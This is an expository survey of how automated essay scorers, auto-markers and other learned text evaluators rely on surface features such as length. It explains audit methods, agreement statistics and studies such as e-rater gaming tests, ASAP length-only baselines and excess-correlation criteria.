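# Surface-feature shortcuts in learned evaluators of text quality, and the audits meant to find them

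## What it means for a text evaluator to rely on a surface feature

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the quality of a text, or picks the better of two texts, after training on human judgements or in response to a written instruction. Such models mark essays, rank machine translations and guide the training of chatbots, mostly where human reading would cost too much or take too long. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) notes that automated scorers in educational testing commonly match or beat trained human raters, but that researchers have often found their marks can be influenced by features unrelated to the skill being tested. Agreement with human raters does not show how a model arrives at its scores. Human raters tend to give long essays high marks, so a model could agree with them fairly well by counting words. Word count is a surface feature,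 a property that a simple program can count without understanding the text. Other examples are the number of distinct words and the number of bold headings. An evaluator relies on a surface feature to the extent that its score changes when the feature changes and the rest of the text stays the same.

Learned evaluators of text come in four main kinds. A fine-tuned essay scorer gives an essay a mark. Developers build one by further training a pretrained language model on essays marked by human raters, usually by minimizing the squared difference between its marks and theirs. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) gives this as a standard training criterion for the closely related markers of spoken English. Testing companies use essay scorers alongside human raters or in place of them. A translation quality metric scores a translation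 using its source sentence, a human reference translation, or both. It learns from human ratings of earlier translations, and researchers use it to compare translation systems. A reward model scores a response to a prompt. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that it scores more highly. A language-model judge is a general language model given a grading instruction before the text. It needs no marked examples and is most often used to compare chatbots' answers.

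### Shortcuts and construct-irrelevant variance

The word "shortcut" in its current sense comes from work on neural networks in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use the object's location and ignore its shape, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the layout changed. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all solved the original task equally well, so no test on pictures of the original kind could have shown which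 one the network used. Similarly, an essay scorer could agree closely with human marks on new essays from the same examination while using almost any rule that happened to work on the training essays.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews. They added it to none of the one-star reviews, all of the five-star reviews, and a share of the others that rose with the rating. BERT, a small language model they trained on these reviews, predicted the star rating correctly 63.4% of the time when the test reviews followed the same pattern and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. For an evaluator, then, a shortcut is a feature it uses because the feature predicts the training scores, even though changing the feature alone does not change the quality of the text.

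Educational testing has older terms for much the same problem. A construct is the ability a test sets out to measure. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two threats to measuring it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick specified that this excess variance is reliable. It recurs from one testing to the next instead of averaging out as random error would, so even a consistent scorer can have a lot of it. He used the term construct-irrelevant easiness for cases where extraneous clues let some people score well in ways unrelated to the ability. An essay padded for a scorer that counts words would be a modern example.

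The two ideas overlap, but Geirhos and colleagues define the fault as a failure to transfer, while Messick defines it by what the score means. A scorer that relies on length might transfer well from one examination to the next, as long as better writers write more in each, but its marks would still reflect something other than writing ability. The problem would show when candidates learned to pad their answers. Scores alone cannot settle what counts as irrelevant, and Messick also warned that deciding this is a "tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas looks irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader construct of "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard.

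### Why length is a hard case

Length is the surface feature that researchers have studied most in essay marking, and it is probably the hardest to dismiss as irrelevant. An argument with reasons, examples and an answered objection takes up room. In a timed test, especially in a foreign language, writing a lot may itself be a sign of command. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) distinguish between an "appropriate heuristic", where raters reward length because good essays need it, and a "judgment bias", where they reward length as such. Most correlations between length and human scores in earlier studies were between 0.50 and 0.70, which either explanation would predict.

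Their own data came from 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, which trained raters had marked for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The team asked how much of the variation in marks word count explained beyond general proficiency, which they estimated from English grades, reading and listening tests, and students' own views of their writing. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation, and adding word count raised this to 62%. Some of the extra 24 points may well be credit for better-developed essays, because the proficiency estimate included no independent measure of writing. Fleckenstein and colleagues at first lean towards reading the increase as bias.

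A second study tried to hold quality constant. The team chose 45 essays so that short, medium and long texts were equally common at each of three expert marks, and 84 trainee teachers marked nine essays each. The trainees preferred shorter texts, giving average marks of 3.11 to short essays, 2.78 to medium and 2.70 to long. Among essays that the experts had marked low, the average fell from 2.33 for short ones to 1.49 for long ones. These results suggest that trainees undervalue length, but Fleckenstein and colleagues note that the experts may instead overvalue it. In that case, a long essay with an expert mark of 3 is weaker than a short essay with the same mark, and the trainees were right. The team found it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters, and concluded that the experts' preference for length is at least partly a sound heuristic. That is a reasonable guess,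 but the experiment does not test it, because matching texts on human marks carries over any bias in those marks.

The answer also depends on the kind of text and on what makes it long. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that an e-mail should be concise, so a scorer that had learned to favour long argumentative essays would be wrong to favour long e-mails. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied "shell language", the stock phrases that frame an argument without adding to it. They checked a detection program on over 200,000 essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, then used it to select essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original marks. This kind of padding therefore seems not to have raised marks on that test, though length as a whole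 may have.

### Informativeness and invariance

Much of the confusion about length comes from conflating two properties that *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes. A feature is informative about a label if knowing the feature changes the odds of the label. A label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature, with everything else fixed, does not change the label. Informativeness depends only on the joint distribution of features and labels, but invariance is a causal claim and requires some account of how the label is produced.

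Eisenstein's example is a set of restaurant reviews of the form "the pizza was delicious", in which the sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. He gives the combinations pizza-positive and sushi-negative a probability of (1 + α)/4 each, and the two opposite combinations (1 − α)/4 each. If the dish named in the review always matches the underlying topic, a pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 80% at α = 0.6. The word "pizza" is then highly informative, yet swapping it for "sushi" in a sentence would not change the sentiment.

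A word can also affect a review's sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive reviews say that a dish was delicious and half that it wasn't disappointing, while half the negative reviews say that it was disappointing and half that it wasn't delicious. "Delicious" then appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it carries no information on its own. But replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. Neither property implies the other, and Eisenstein concludes that nobody can call a correlation spurious without knowledge of the task.

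Essay length doesn't fit neatly into either of his cases. It helps predict human marks, but whether it should affect the mark depends on what the extra words are. Repeating a paragraph should not raise the mark, but adding an objection and answering it probably should. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such mixed features, correlated with the label and also partly relevant to it, are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Because different ways of changing length should affect the mark differently, any claim about reliance on length has to specify the edit.

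Showing that an evaluator is sound also requires more than one kind of edit. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the correct label. Invariance tests alone are not enough, because a scorer that gave every essay a 3 would pass all of them.

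### Two measures of agreement

Two statistics do most of the work in this field. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how well two sets of ordered grades agree, with a correction for chance. It compares the average squared gap between the two marks of each essay with the average squared gap across every possible pairing of one rater's marks with the other's:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared gap, same essay) / (mean squared gap, all pairings)

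QWK is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Because the gaps are squared, a two-grade disagreement counts four times as much as a one-grade disagreement. For comparison, the two trained raters of the TOEFL essays above reached a QWK of 0.67.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the marks and compares only the order in which two quantities place the texts. With dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of text i, and n texts without ties, the formula is

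ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation ranges from −1, when two measures put the texts in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders are the same. Tied texts each receive the average of the ranks they occupy. Unlike quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), it can also compare marks with a measure on a different scale, such as word count.

In an invented example, a human rater and two scorers mark five essays from 1 to 6. Scorer P bases its marks only on word count. Scorer Q judges the essays exactly as the human does but gives each one a mark lower.

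| Essay | Words | Human | Scorer P | Scorer Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 240 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 360 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 420 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Scorer P, a word counter, misses four of the five essays by one mark. Its average squared gap from the human marks is 0.8, against 4 across all pairings, so its QWK is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. Scorer Q, a slightly severe copy of the human rater, misses all five by one mark. Its average squared gap is 1, against 5 across all pairings, so its QWK is also 0.8. QWK, the usual measure of scoring quality, therefore doesn't distinguish the two scorers, but rank correlation with the human marks does, at 0.8 for P and 1 for Q.

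### Three levels of evidence

The example also shows why three questions about a feature need separate answers: whether it predicts the human scores, whether it correlates with the evaluator's scores, and whether the evaluator's score changes when only the feature changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, turned these questions into an audit with three levels. They designed it for guards, programs that approve or block the actions of AI agents, but the definitions apply to text evaluators with little change. They split each record x into the cue under audit, z, and the remaining context needed for a proper judgement, s. The label is y, and the evaluator's decision is g(x).

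Label predictability asks how well a deliberately crude rule r, which has access to the cue alone, recovers the labels:

S_pred(r) = M({(r(zᵢ), yᵢ)})

M is any suitable measure of discrimination or agreement; for essay marks it could be QWK. If r is Scorer P's word-counting rule, S_pred for the five essays is 0.8. A length-only baseline, which scores texts using only their length, is a measurement of this kind. A high value shows that the cue predicts the labels in this collection. It does not show that the cue is irrelevant to quality, or that any particular evaluator uses it.

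Observational association compares the evaluator's decisions on texts with the cue and texts without it, inside some comparison group C, where a(z) is 1 if the cue is present:

Δ_assoc(C) = E[g(x) | a(z) = 1, x in C] − E[g(x) | a(z) = 0, x in C]

The same subtraction works for marks as for yes-or-no decisions. If essays of 300 words or more count as long, Scorer Q gives long essays an average of 3.67 marks and short ones 2, a gap of 1.67. Yet Q does not use length. It follows the human marks, which tend to be higher for the longer essays in this set of five. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore treat an association only as a reason to test a cue by experiment. Restricting C to texts with the same human mark removes some of the confounding, but the problem encountered in the trainee-teacher study still applies.

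Paired decision sensitivity is the experiment. An edit T changes the cue and leaves the context alone, and for an evaluator that always gives the same answer to the same input, the flip rate is the share of texts whose decision changes:

p_flip(T) = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ g(T(xᵢ))]

The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose the edit repeats each essay's closing paragraph until the essay reaches 420 words. Scorer P raises its mark for four of the five essays (A, B, C and D), so its flip rate is 0.8. If Scorer Q leaves all five marks unchanged, its flip rate is 0. Only this level supports a claim that an evaluator's output depends on the cue, and only for the edit tested. A claim that the dependence is spurious also requires the edit to preserve what the evaluator is supposed to measure. Repeated paragraphs don't justify a higher mark, but a rater could fairly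 lower the mark for them, so this edit meets that requirement only when the mark goes up.

Language-model judges are harder to measure because they can return different answers to the same text. For these judges, Demirkiran and Ernstberger replace the flip rate with the average change in the probability of a given decision, which they estimate from repeated calls on the original and edited versions. They interleave the calls in case the system drifts over time, and add a placebo edit that alters only the formatting to measure how much the probability changes when the content stays the same.

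An evaluator may rely on a feature even if editing that feature leaves its decision unchanged. The underlying score may have moved without crossing a decision boundary; for example, 3.6 and 4.4 both round to 4. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also warn that a decision can survive an edit because another cue carries the same information. Suppose a scorer passes any essay with more than 300 words or more than 150 distinct words, and an essay has 340 words, 170 of them distinct. If repeated words are cut until 290 words remain, the essay still passes on its distinct-word count. If the original length is kept but rarer words are replaced with common ones until only 140 are distinct, it passes on its word count. The essay fails only if an edit lowers both counts enough. Even careful tests of each feature alone would therefore find no change in the decision, although the scorer uses only surface features.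 The same redundancy can mislead permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across texts and measures the rise in a model's error.

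## Essay scorers against a length-only baseline

### Page's proxies and the tests of e-rater

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s with Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade. Computers of that time could not judge whether an argument was sound, so the program counted simple features and used them as proxies for writing quality. Many of its successors also extract features and combine them statistically to predict human marks. That procedure rewards any feature that varies with the marks, even if it has nothing to do with good writing. Length varies very closely with the marks, and Fleckenstein and colleagues quote a review of writing research that called length probably the strongest predictor of quality.

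The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL, has used a scorer called e-rater since 1999. Its researchers soon checked how much the program added to a word count. Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that an early version explained little of the variation in human marks on TOEFL essays beyond what length already explained. In terms of R², the share of variation that a model explains, the quantity of interest is

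gain = R²(length and e-rater) − R²(length alone)

A gain near zero means that e-rater's marks contain almost no information about the human marks beyond what a word count provides. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study in which length alone (the number of words and its square) accounted for 53% of the variation in human ratings.

A later version, e-rater01, predicted human marks significantly better and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein attributed this to its greater use of topical content and measures of vocabulary complexity and variety. A program can count how varied the vocabulary is, so part of the improvement may have come from adding surface features other than length. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in marks from Criterion, a scoring system based on e-rater.

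In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) asked people to fool e-rater, an early example of the altered-essay tests that researchers now run on newer scorers. The 27 writers, who included linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, read a description of how e-rater worked and then wrote 63 essays, most of them meant to score too high or too low. They succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to score too high, but in only 10 of 24 attempts to score too low. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) summarize the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*.

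E-rater came within a point of a human reader's score on about 65% of these essays, compared with 93% in a companion study of ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. Good agreement on ordinary essays was therefore a poor guide to how e-rater would score essays by people who knew its rules.

Essays with repeated paragraphs produced some of the widest gaps between e-rater's scores and the human readers' scores. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times and received the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest possible score from a human. The essay shows that e-rater did not check whether extra text added anything. But the repetition also multiplied the cue words and complex sentences that e-rater looked for, so the essay does not prove that e-rater rewarded length itself, although people often cite it as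 proof. A cleaner test of length would have padded the essay with text that contained none of these features.

### Perelman's critique and the replies

Les Perelman criticised machine scorers in a 2014 article titled "When 'the state of the art' is counting words". As Jeon and Strube (2021) summarise it in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, he argued that the scorers relied on length and did well on the field's standard collection of essays because length and marks were so highly correlated there. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman also blamed the tests, arguing that short time limits make length the main predictor of the score. If he is right, replacing the scorer would solve only part of the problem, because the human marks it learns from would still depend on how much a candidate can write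 in the time allowed.

Perelman also helped to make this point with the BABEL Generator, a program that produces incoherent essays containing the proxies that scoring engines measure. He reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that several commercial engines gave these essays high marks. The generator did not vary length alone, so this result bears on proxies in general.

ETS responded partly by adding detectors. Later versions of e-rater flagged essays with repeated paragraphs and sent them to human raters, and in 2018 ETS researchers reported on an advisory that flags essays from the BABEL Generator. These detectors stop known tricks but do not change the weights e-rater applies to ordinary essays.

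The way ETS used e-rater's marks was a better safeguard. Wendler and Bridgeman explain that by 2014 the GRE used e-rater only to check human marks. If its mark was close to the human rater's, the human mark stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the final mark came from the human ratings alone. E-rater therefore could not directly raise the mark of a padded essay, though human raters who liked long essays still could.

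ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, gave essays from mainland China marks more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. Later research at ETS suggested that the program overvalued long essays, was too lenient about grammatical errors and sometimes undervalued content. A bias towards length can therefore favour one group of candidates over another even when no one is trying to cheat.

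### The ASAP essays and a network scaled by length

The standard collection that Perelman criticised is ASAP, named after the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition organised by the Hewlett Foundation. Its public training set contains 12,976 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, written in response to eight prompts. Some prompts asked for persuasive writing, some for a story, and the rest for an answer based on a source text. Each essay has marks from two human raters and a final mark that resolves any difference between them. The scales run from 0–3 on some prompts to 0–60 on another, so researchers usually calculate QWK separately for each prompt and then average the results to get the macro QWK.

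Jeon and Strube measured the correlation between essay length and marks. Across the eight prompts, the average Spearman correlation was 0.707, and the average Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, was 0.702. For a collection of TOEFL essays, the figures were 0.568 and 0.591.

They then built a very simple scorer to see how far a stronger length signal would take it. Their scorer was a recurrent network, which reads an essay word by word and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. Networks of this type commonly average the vectors, dividing their sum by the number of words in the essay. Jeon and Strube divided the sum by the average length of all essays on the same prompt. If L is the length of an essay and L̄ is the average length, the change amounts to

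new summary = ordinary average × (L / L̄)

On a prompt whose essays average 300 words, a 150-word essay therefore gets half its ordinary vector, and a 450-word essay gets one and a half times its own. This change raised the macro QWK on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, slightly above the 0.764 of more elaborate neural scorers. On the TOEFL essays, where length and marks are less closely related, the share of essays that the network assigned to the correct one of three levels barely changed, from 64.2% to 64.0%. Jeon and Strube concluded that the success of earlier networks might be partly due to the correlation between length and marks in ASAP.

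The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, partly because Jeon and Strube's network reads every word of the essay and so is not a length-only baseline. Also, about 70% of the total gain came from the eighth prompt, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. The average gain on the other seven prompts was about 0.01. They report that the eighth prompt has the weakest correlation between length and marks, so a better length signal should have helped least there. The ordinary average may have worked poorly for some other reason on that prompt, which has by far the widest scale.

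Replacing the recurrent network with XLNet, a pretrained language model, raised the ordinary average to 0.766, and scaling by length then added only 0.001. XLNet may already have encoded length, or it may have captured enough of the content to make length unnecessary, but the two scores can't distinguish these explanations.

Jeon and Strube's alternative compared the words of each essay with the words of essays that had received low, middling or high marks. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

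KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the share of word x in the essays at one level, and q(x) is its share in the essay being scored. The scorer received one such number for each level. It reached 0.772 with the recurrent network and 0.786 with XLNet, compared with 0.785 for the best earlier method. It also reached 72.8% on the TOEFL essays, one percentage point more than XLNet alone.

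The content measure helps, but the scorer still depends on length. Jeon and Strube added the measure to the network that already scaled its summary by length. The divergence also depends on length, because a short essay has room for fewer of the words that are common at each level, and the formula heavily penalizes an essay when a common word is rare or missing. A 100-word essay could be entirely on topic and still look further from the high-scoring essays than a rambling 500-word one.

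### A baseline that sees only length

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested a true length-only baseline on ASAP. They mainly wanted to know whether schools could mark essays on their own computers without sending students' work to an outside company. They chose four open language models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that could all run on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The models received no marked examples and scored 1,199 essays, about 150 from each prompt, sampled to preserve the distribution of marks.

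In the holistic condition, a model gave each essay one overall mark. In the trait condition, it gave separate marks from 0 to 10 for qualities such as organization or use of the source text. The team averaged these trait marks and converted the average to the prompt's scale in one of two ways. The plain method mapped 0 to the bottom of that scale and 10 to the top. The other method, min-max mapping, mapped the lowest average from the model's marks on that prompt to the bottom and the highest to the top.

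The length-only baseline used the same min-max mapping, with length in place of the trait average. It first finds the shortest and longest essays on a prompt, L_min and L_max. It then places each essay between them:

u = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

The shortest essay gets u = 0 and the longest gets u = 1. If the scale runs from lo to hi, the mark is

mark = lo + u × (hi − lo)

rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose the shortest essay on the first prompt has 100 words and the longest has 700. An essay of 340 words then gets u = 240/600 = 0.4. The scale for that prompt runs from 2 to 12, so its mark is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6. Nothing in this calculation uses the human marks, or any property of the essay except its length.

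| Scorer | Holistic mark | Traits, plain average | Traits, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.056 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.162 | 0.336 | 0.353 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.229 | 0.345 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.388 |
| Length only | – | – | 0.523 |

The length-only baseline reached a macro QWK of 0.523, well above all twelve model configurations. The best model, Qwen2.5-3B with min-max mapping, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.332 to 0.421, so sampling error in its score is unlikely to explain the gap. The two human raters reached 0.769 on the same essays.

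The mapping strongly affects the result. Qwen2.5-3B gave nearly all its trait marks between 2 and 4 out of 10, perhaps partly because it was instructed to act as a "strict but fair" teacher. Plain averaging put most essays near the bottom of the scale and gave a QWK of 0.204. Min-max mapping spread the same marks across the whole scale and nearly doubled the QWK. Nguyen and colleagues also tried fixing the minimum and maximum in advance from 30 separate essays per prompt, as a school would have to do if it marked essays one at a time. The best QWK then fell slightly, to 0.362. They did not report the length-only baseline for this condition, so the comparison with the baseline's 0.523 is fair only when both scorers can use the whole batch.

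The models Nguyen and colleagues tested probably rank essays less well than a word count would. The baseline's higher QWK doesn't show this by itself, because QWK also penalises a scorer for using the scale badly, but the rank correlations support it. The best average Spearman correlation between any model's marks for a single trait and the human marks was 0.57, for use of the source text. Jeon and Strube's figure for length across ASAP was 0.707. However, the samples differ, and a combination of traits might do better than any one of them.

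On the other hand, 0.523 probably underestimates how well a length-only baseline can perform. The rule assumes that marks rise linearly with length, and a single very long essay lowers the mark of every other essay on its prompt. A curve fitted to some human marks could avoid both problems.

### Why errors fall with length

A length-only baseline that beats every model might suggest that the models would do better if they rewarded length more. Nguyen and colleagues looked at this by dividing the essays into four groups by length and calculating the average signed error in each:

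signed error = (model's mark − human mark) / (hi − lo)

A positive value means the model scored essays higher than the human raters did. The error fell as essays got longer in eleven of the twelve configurations. With holistic marks, it fell by 0.19 to 0.36 of the scale from the shortest group to the longest. Qwen2.5-1.5B's error, for instance, went from +0.22 to −0.07, so it overrated short essays and slightly underrated long ones. Qwen2.5-3B underrated essays of every length, and underrated the long ones most.

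Nguyen and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the verbosity bias found in large language-model judges, which tend to favour longer answers. They conclude that the small models make too little use of length and warn that students who write the most would lose the most marks.

That is true relative to the human marks, but it doesn't mean that the models penalize long essays. A scorer that gave every essay the same mark would show the same pattern. Suppose that mark was 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, while human marks averaged 1 for the shortest group and 2.5 for the longest. The scorer's signed error would fall from +0.33 to −0.17, a larger drop than any of the holistic ones above. Human marks rise steeply with length in ASAP, so the signed error of any scorer whose marks rise less steeply will fall with length.

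The results for trait marks fit this explanation. With min-max mapping, the drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 0.29 to 0.05, and SmolLM2's error stayed at about −0.08 at every length. A level error means the model's marks rise with length about as fast as the human marks do. Scoring by traits may have made the models more sensitive to whatever distinguishes longer essays, but min-max mapping also stretches the marks, which steepens any relation they already have with length. Testing whether a model penalises length would require lengthening an essay without changing its quality and marking it again.

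### How much a strong baseline can settle

A length-only baseline is an extreme kind of partial-input baseline, a model given only part of the information the task requires. Its success shows that the human marks on ASAP do not clearly separate length from quality, but it does not show whether any given scorer uses length.

The correlations show how wide the uncertainty is. Let r_HL be the Pearson correlation between human marks and length, and r_HS the correlation between human marks and a scorer's marks. The correlation between the scorer's marks and length, r_SL, must then lie within

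r_HL × r_HS ± √((1 − r_HL²)(1 − r_HS²))

If human marks correlate 0.70 with length (r_HL), roughly the ASAP figure, and a scorer correlates 0.80 with the human marks, the scorer's own correlation with length (r_SL) can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. A scorer that is almost a pure word counter could therefore agree with the human raters exactly as well as one whose marks have very little to do with length. Even a precise value of r_SL would not by itself show how much the scorer relies on length. If this scorer's errors were unrelated to length, its marks would still correlate 0.56 with length because the human marks do.

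Whether a scorer falls above or below the length-only baseline doesn't show how much it relies on length. The models in Nguyen and colleagues' study fell well short of the baseline's QWK of 0.523, so they don't reproduce the length rule, but they may still give some weight to length. The neural scorers that reach 0.76 or more must use something besides that rule, though length could be a large part of what they use. Developers should report the baseline anyway, because without it a reader might take a QWK of 0.388 as a sign that the model has learned to judge essays reasonably well.

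A more useful test set would include enough good short essays and poor long ones to test a scorer on each, whereas more essays of the same kind would not help much. Someone would also have to judge the essays' quality by a standard that does not depend on length.

### Ten simple counts against a language model

Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar (2025), in *Context is Enough*, found a similar weakness in a larger model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a rubric but no examples, and had it mark essays for organization on the first two ASAP prompts and for cohesion, or how well the text holds together, on ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,483 essays on 44 prompts. The model reached a QWK of 0.49 on the ASAP essays and 0.36 on ELLIPSE. A regression on ten simple linguistic features did better on both, by a smaller margin on ELLIPSE.

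The ten "linguistic" features are simple totals, including the numbers of words, sentences, characters, nouns and difficult words. Even the measure of unusual vocabulary is a count of words that occur only once. None of the features is adjusted for essay length, so nearly all of them will rise when a student writes more. The regression is therefore close to a length-only baseline with some information about vocabulary added. It also had an advantage over Nguyen and colleagues' baseline because it learned its weights from human marks on other essays in the same collection.

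Sunny and colleagues then added a measure of how predictable each sentence was from the sentences before it. Agreement improved further, so the counts had not captured everything the raters rewarded. But the measure also improved predictions of traits that have little to do with the flow of a text. Human marks for different traits tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which quality a feature reflects. Word count has the same problem. It may predict marks for organization because longer essays are better organized, or because raters who are impressed by an essay mark it up on every trait.

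### When length is fair evidence of quality

Some studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues review support the view that length reflects real qualities. In a study of essays for the SAT, an American college admissions test, word count explained 39% of the variation in scores. The researchers defended this on the ground that arguments need space. Another study found that longer texts typically contain more of the words and phrases that connect ideas, which improves quality ratings.

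In a study of primary school writing, length correlated 0.62 with both overall quality and ratings of content and communication, but only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. It seems more likely that the longer texts had more in them than that raters were simply impressed by length, which might have made them more generous about grammar and spelling too. But errors are easier to check than content, so raters may have let length influence them only where they had more room for judgment.

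Experience does not seem to reduce raters' preference for length. Two studies found a slightly stronger correlation between length and marks among experienced raters than among novices. Experienced raters may have learned what length is good evidence of, or they may have developed a habit of rewarding it. One proposal is to train raters on sample essays that vary in length at every mark. The equivalent for a learned scorer would be a training set in which long weak essays and short strong ones are both common.

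## Comparing machine marks with human marks, feature by feature

A length-only baseline does not use a particular scorer's marks. A more direct audit measures how strongly those marks correlate with a feature such as length, then compares that with the same correlation for human marks. The assumption is that a sound scorer should reward length about as much as human raters do.

### The excess-correlation criterion

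Gao and colleagues turned this comparison into a criterion for auto-markers, which score recordings of people speaking English as a second language. With y for the human marks, ŷ for the machine marks and z for the feature, they hold that a shortcut is present when

ρ(ŷ, z) ≫ ρ(y, z)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. They set no threshold for how much larger the first correlation has to be. The feature does not have to be an input to the marker, so the test works even for a neural network that receives only raw audio.

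The recordings came from Speak & Improve, a free website where learners take practice speaking tests. Learners answer questions about themselves, give an opinion, describe a diagram and respond to questions on a topic (Knill, Nicholls and colleagues, 2024, *Speak & Improve Corpus 2025*). Human annotators marked each part from 1 to 6, and the overall mark is the average. Answers had time limits of between 10 seconds and a minute, so learners could not add many words by talking for longer. Someone who fits more words into a minute is usually speaking faster or pausing less. The marking criteria include "hesitation/extent", so there is more reason to count length here than in most essay tests.

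Gao and colleagues compared three markers on 300 test submissions. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small pretrained language model, on transcripts from an automatic speech recogniser. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general language model, marked the same transcripts zero-shot, with instructions but no training on marked answers. The third marker was wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on speech, which they fine-tuned on the recordings. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

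| Marks | Human marks | Word count | Distinct words | Speaking time | Recogniser's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.657 |
| ModernBERT (text) | 0.758 | 0.872 | 0.911 | – | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (text) | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.792 | – | 0.719 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (audio) | 0.612 | 0.780 | – | 0.705 | 0.514 |

ModernBERT's marks follow word count much more closely than the human marks do, and wav2vec's follow speaking time much more closely. Gao and colleagues conclude that both models rely too heavily on these features. Qwen's correlation with word count is closer to the human one. The researchers suggest this is because Qwen was not trained on the task and so had no chance to learn its shortcuts.

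The last column shows that Qwen's marks correlate more strongly than the human marks do with the speech recogniser's confidence scores for each word, although Qwen received neither the scores nor the recordings. Unclear speech probably produces garbled transcripts, which get low marks. The result is a first reason for doubt, because an excess correlation can appear for a feature that the marker cannot access directly.

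### Why accurate prediction produces an excess

A more general problem is that human marks are noisy. Suppose two learners each say 60 words and deserve a 2, while two others say 120 words and deserve a 4. An inconsistent rater gives one learner in each pair a mark too many and the other a mark too few. The human marks are 1 and 3 for the short answers and 3 and 5 for the long ones, and their Pearson correlation with word count is 0.71. If a machine gave all four learners the marks they deserved, the correlation would be 1. The criterion would flag this machine only because it marks more accurately than the rater.

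The size of the excess follows from a short derivation, which is not in Gao and colleagues' paper. Let m be the average human mark for a given text, or more exactly the expected mark given everything in the text. A marker trained to minimise squared error is trying to predict m. Any single human mark can then be written as

y = m + e

where e is the part of the mark that the text does not predict. Because e averages zero for every text, it has no correlation with anything calculated from the text. That includes both the feature z and m itself, so

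Cov(y, z) = Cov(m, z) and Cov(y, m) = Var(m)

The second equation means that the correlation between m and the human marks, r(y, m), equals sd(m)/sd(y). The correlation between m and the feature is therefore

r(m, z) = Cov(y, z) / (sd(m) × sd(z)) = r(y, z) / r(y, m)

An ideal marker, one that predicts the average human mark, has a correlation with any text feature equal to the human marks' correlation with that feature divided by the marker's correlation with the human marks. Since the divisor is below 1, the marker correlates more strongly than human marks do with any feature that correlates with human marks.

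For ModernBERT and word count, the formula gives a correlation of 0.659/0.758 = 0.869, and the observed correlation is 0.872. For distinct words, it gives 0.897, and the observed correlation is 0.911. Accurate prediction of noisy marks would produce nearly all of the apparent over-reliance.

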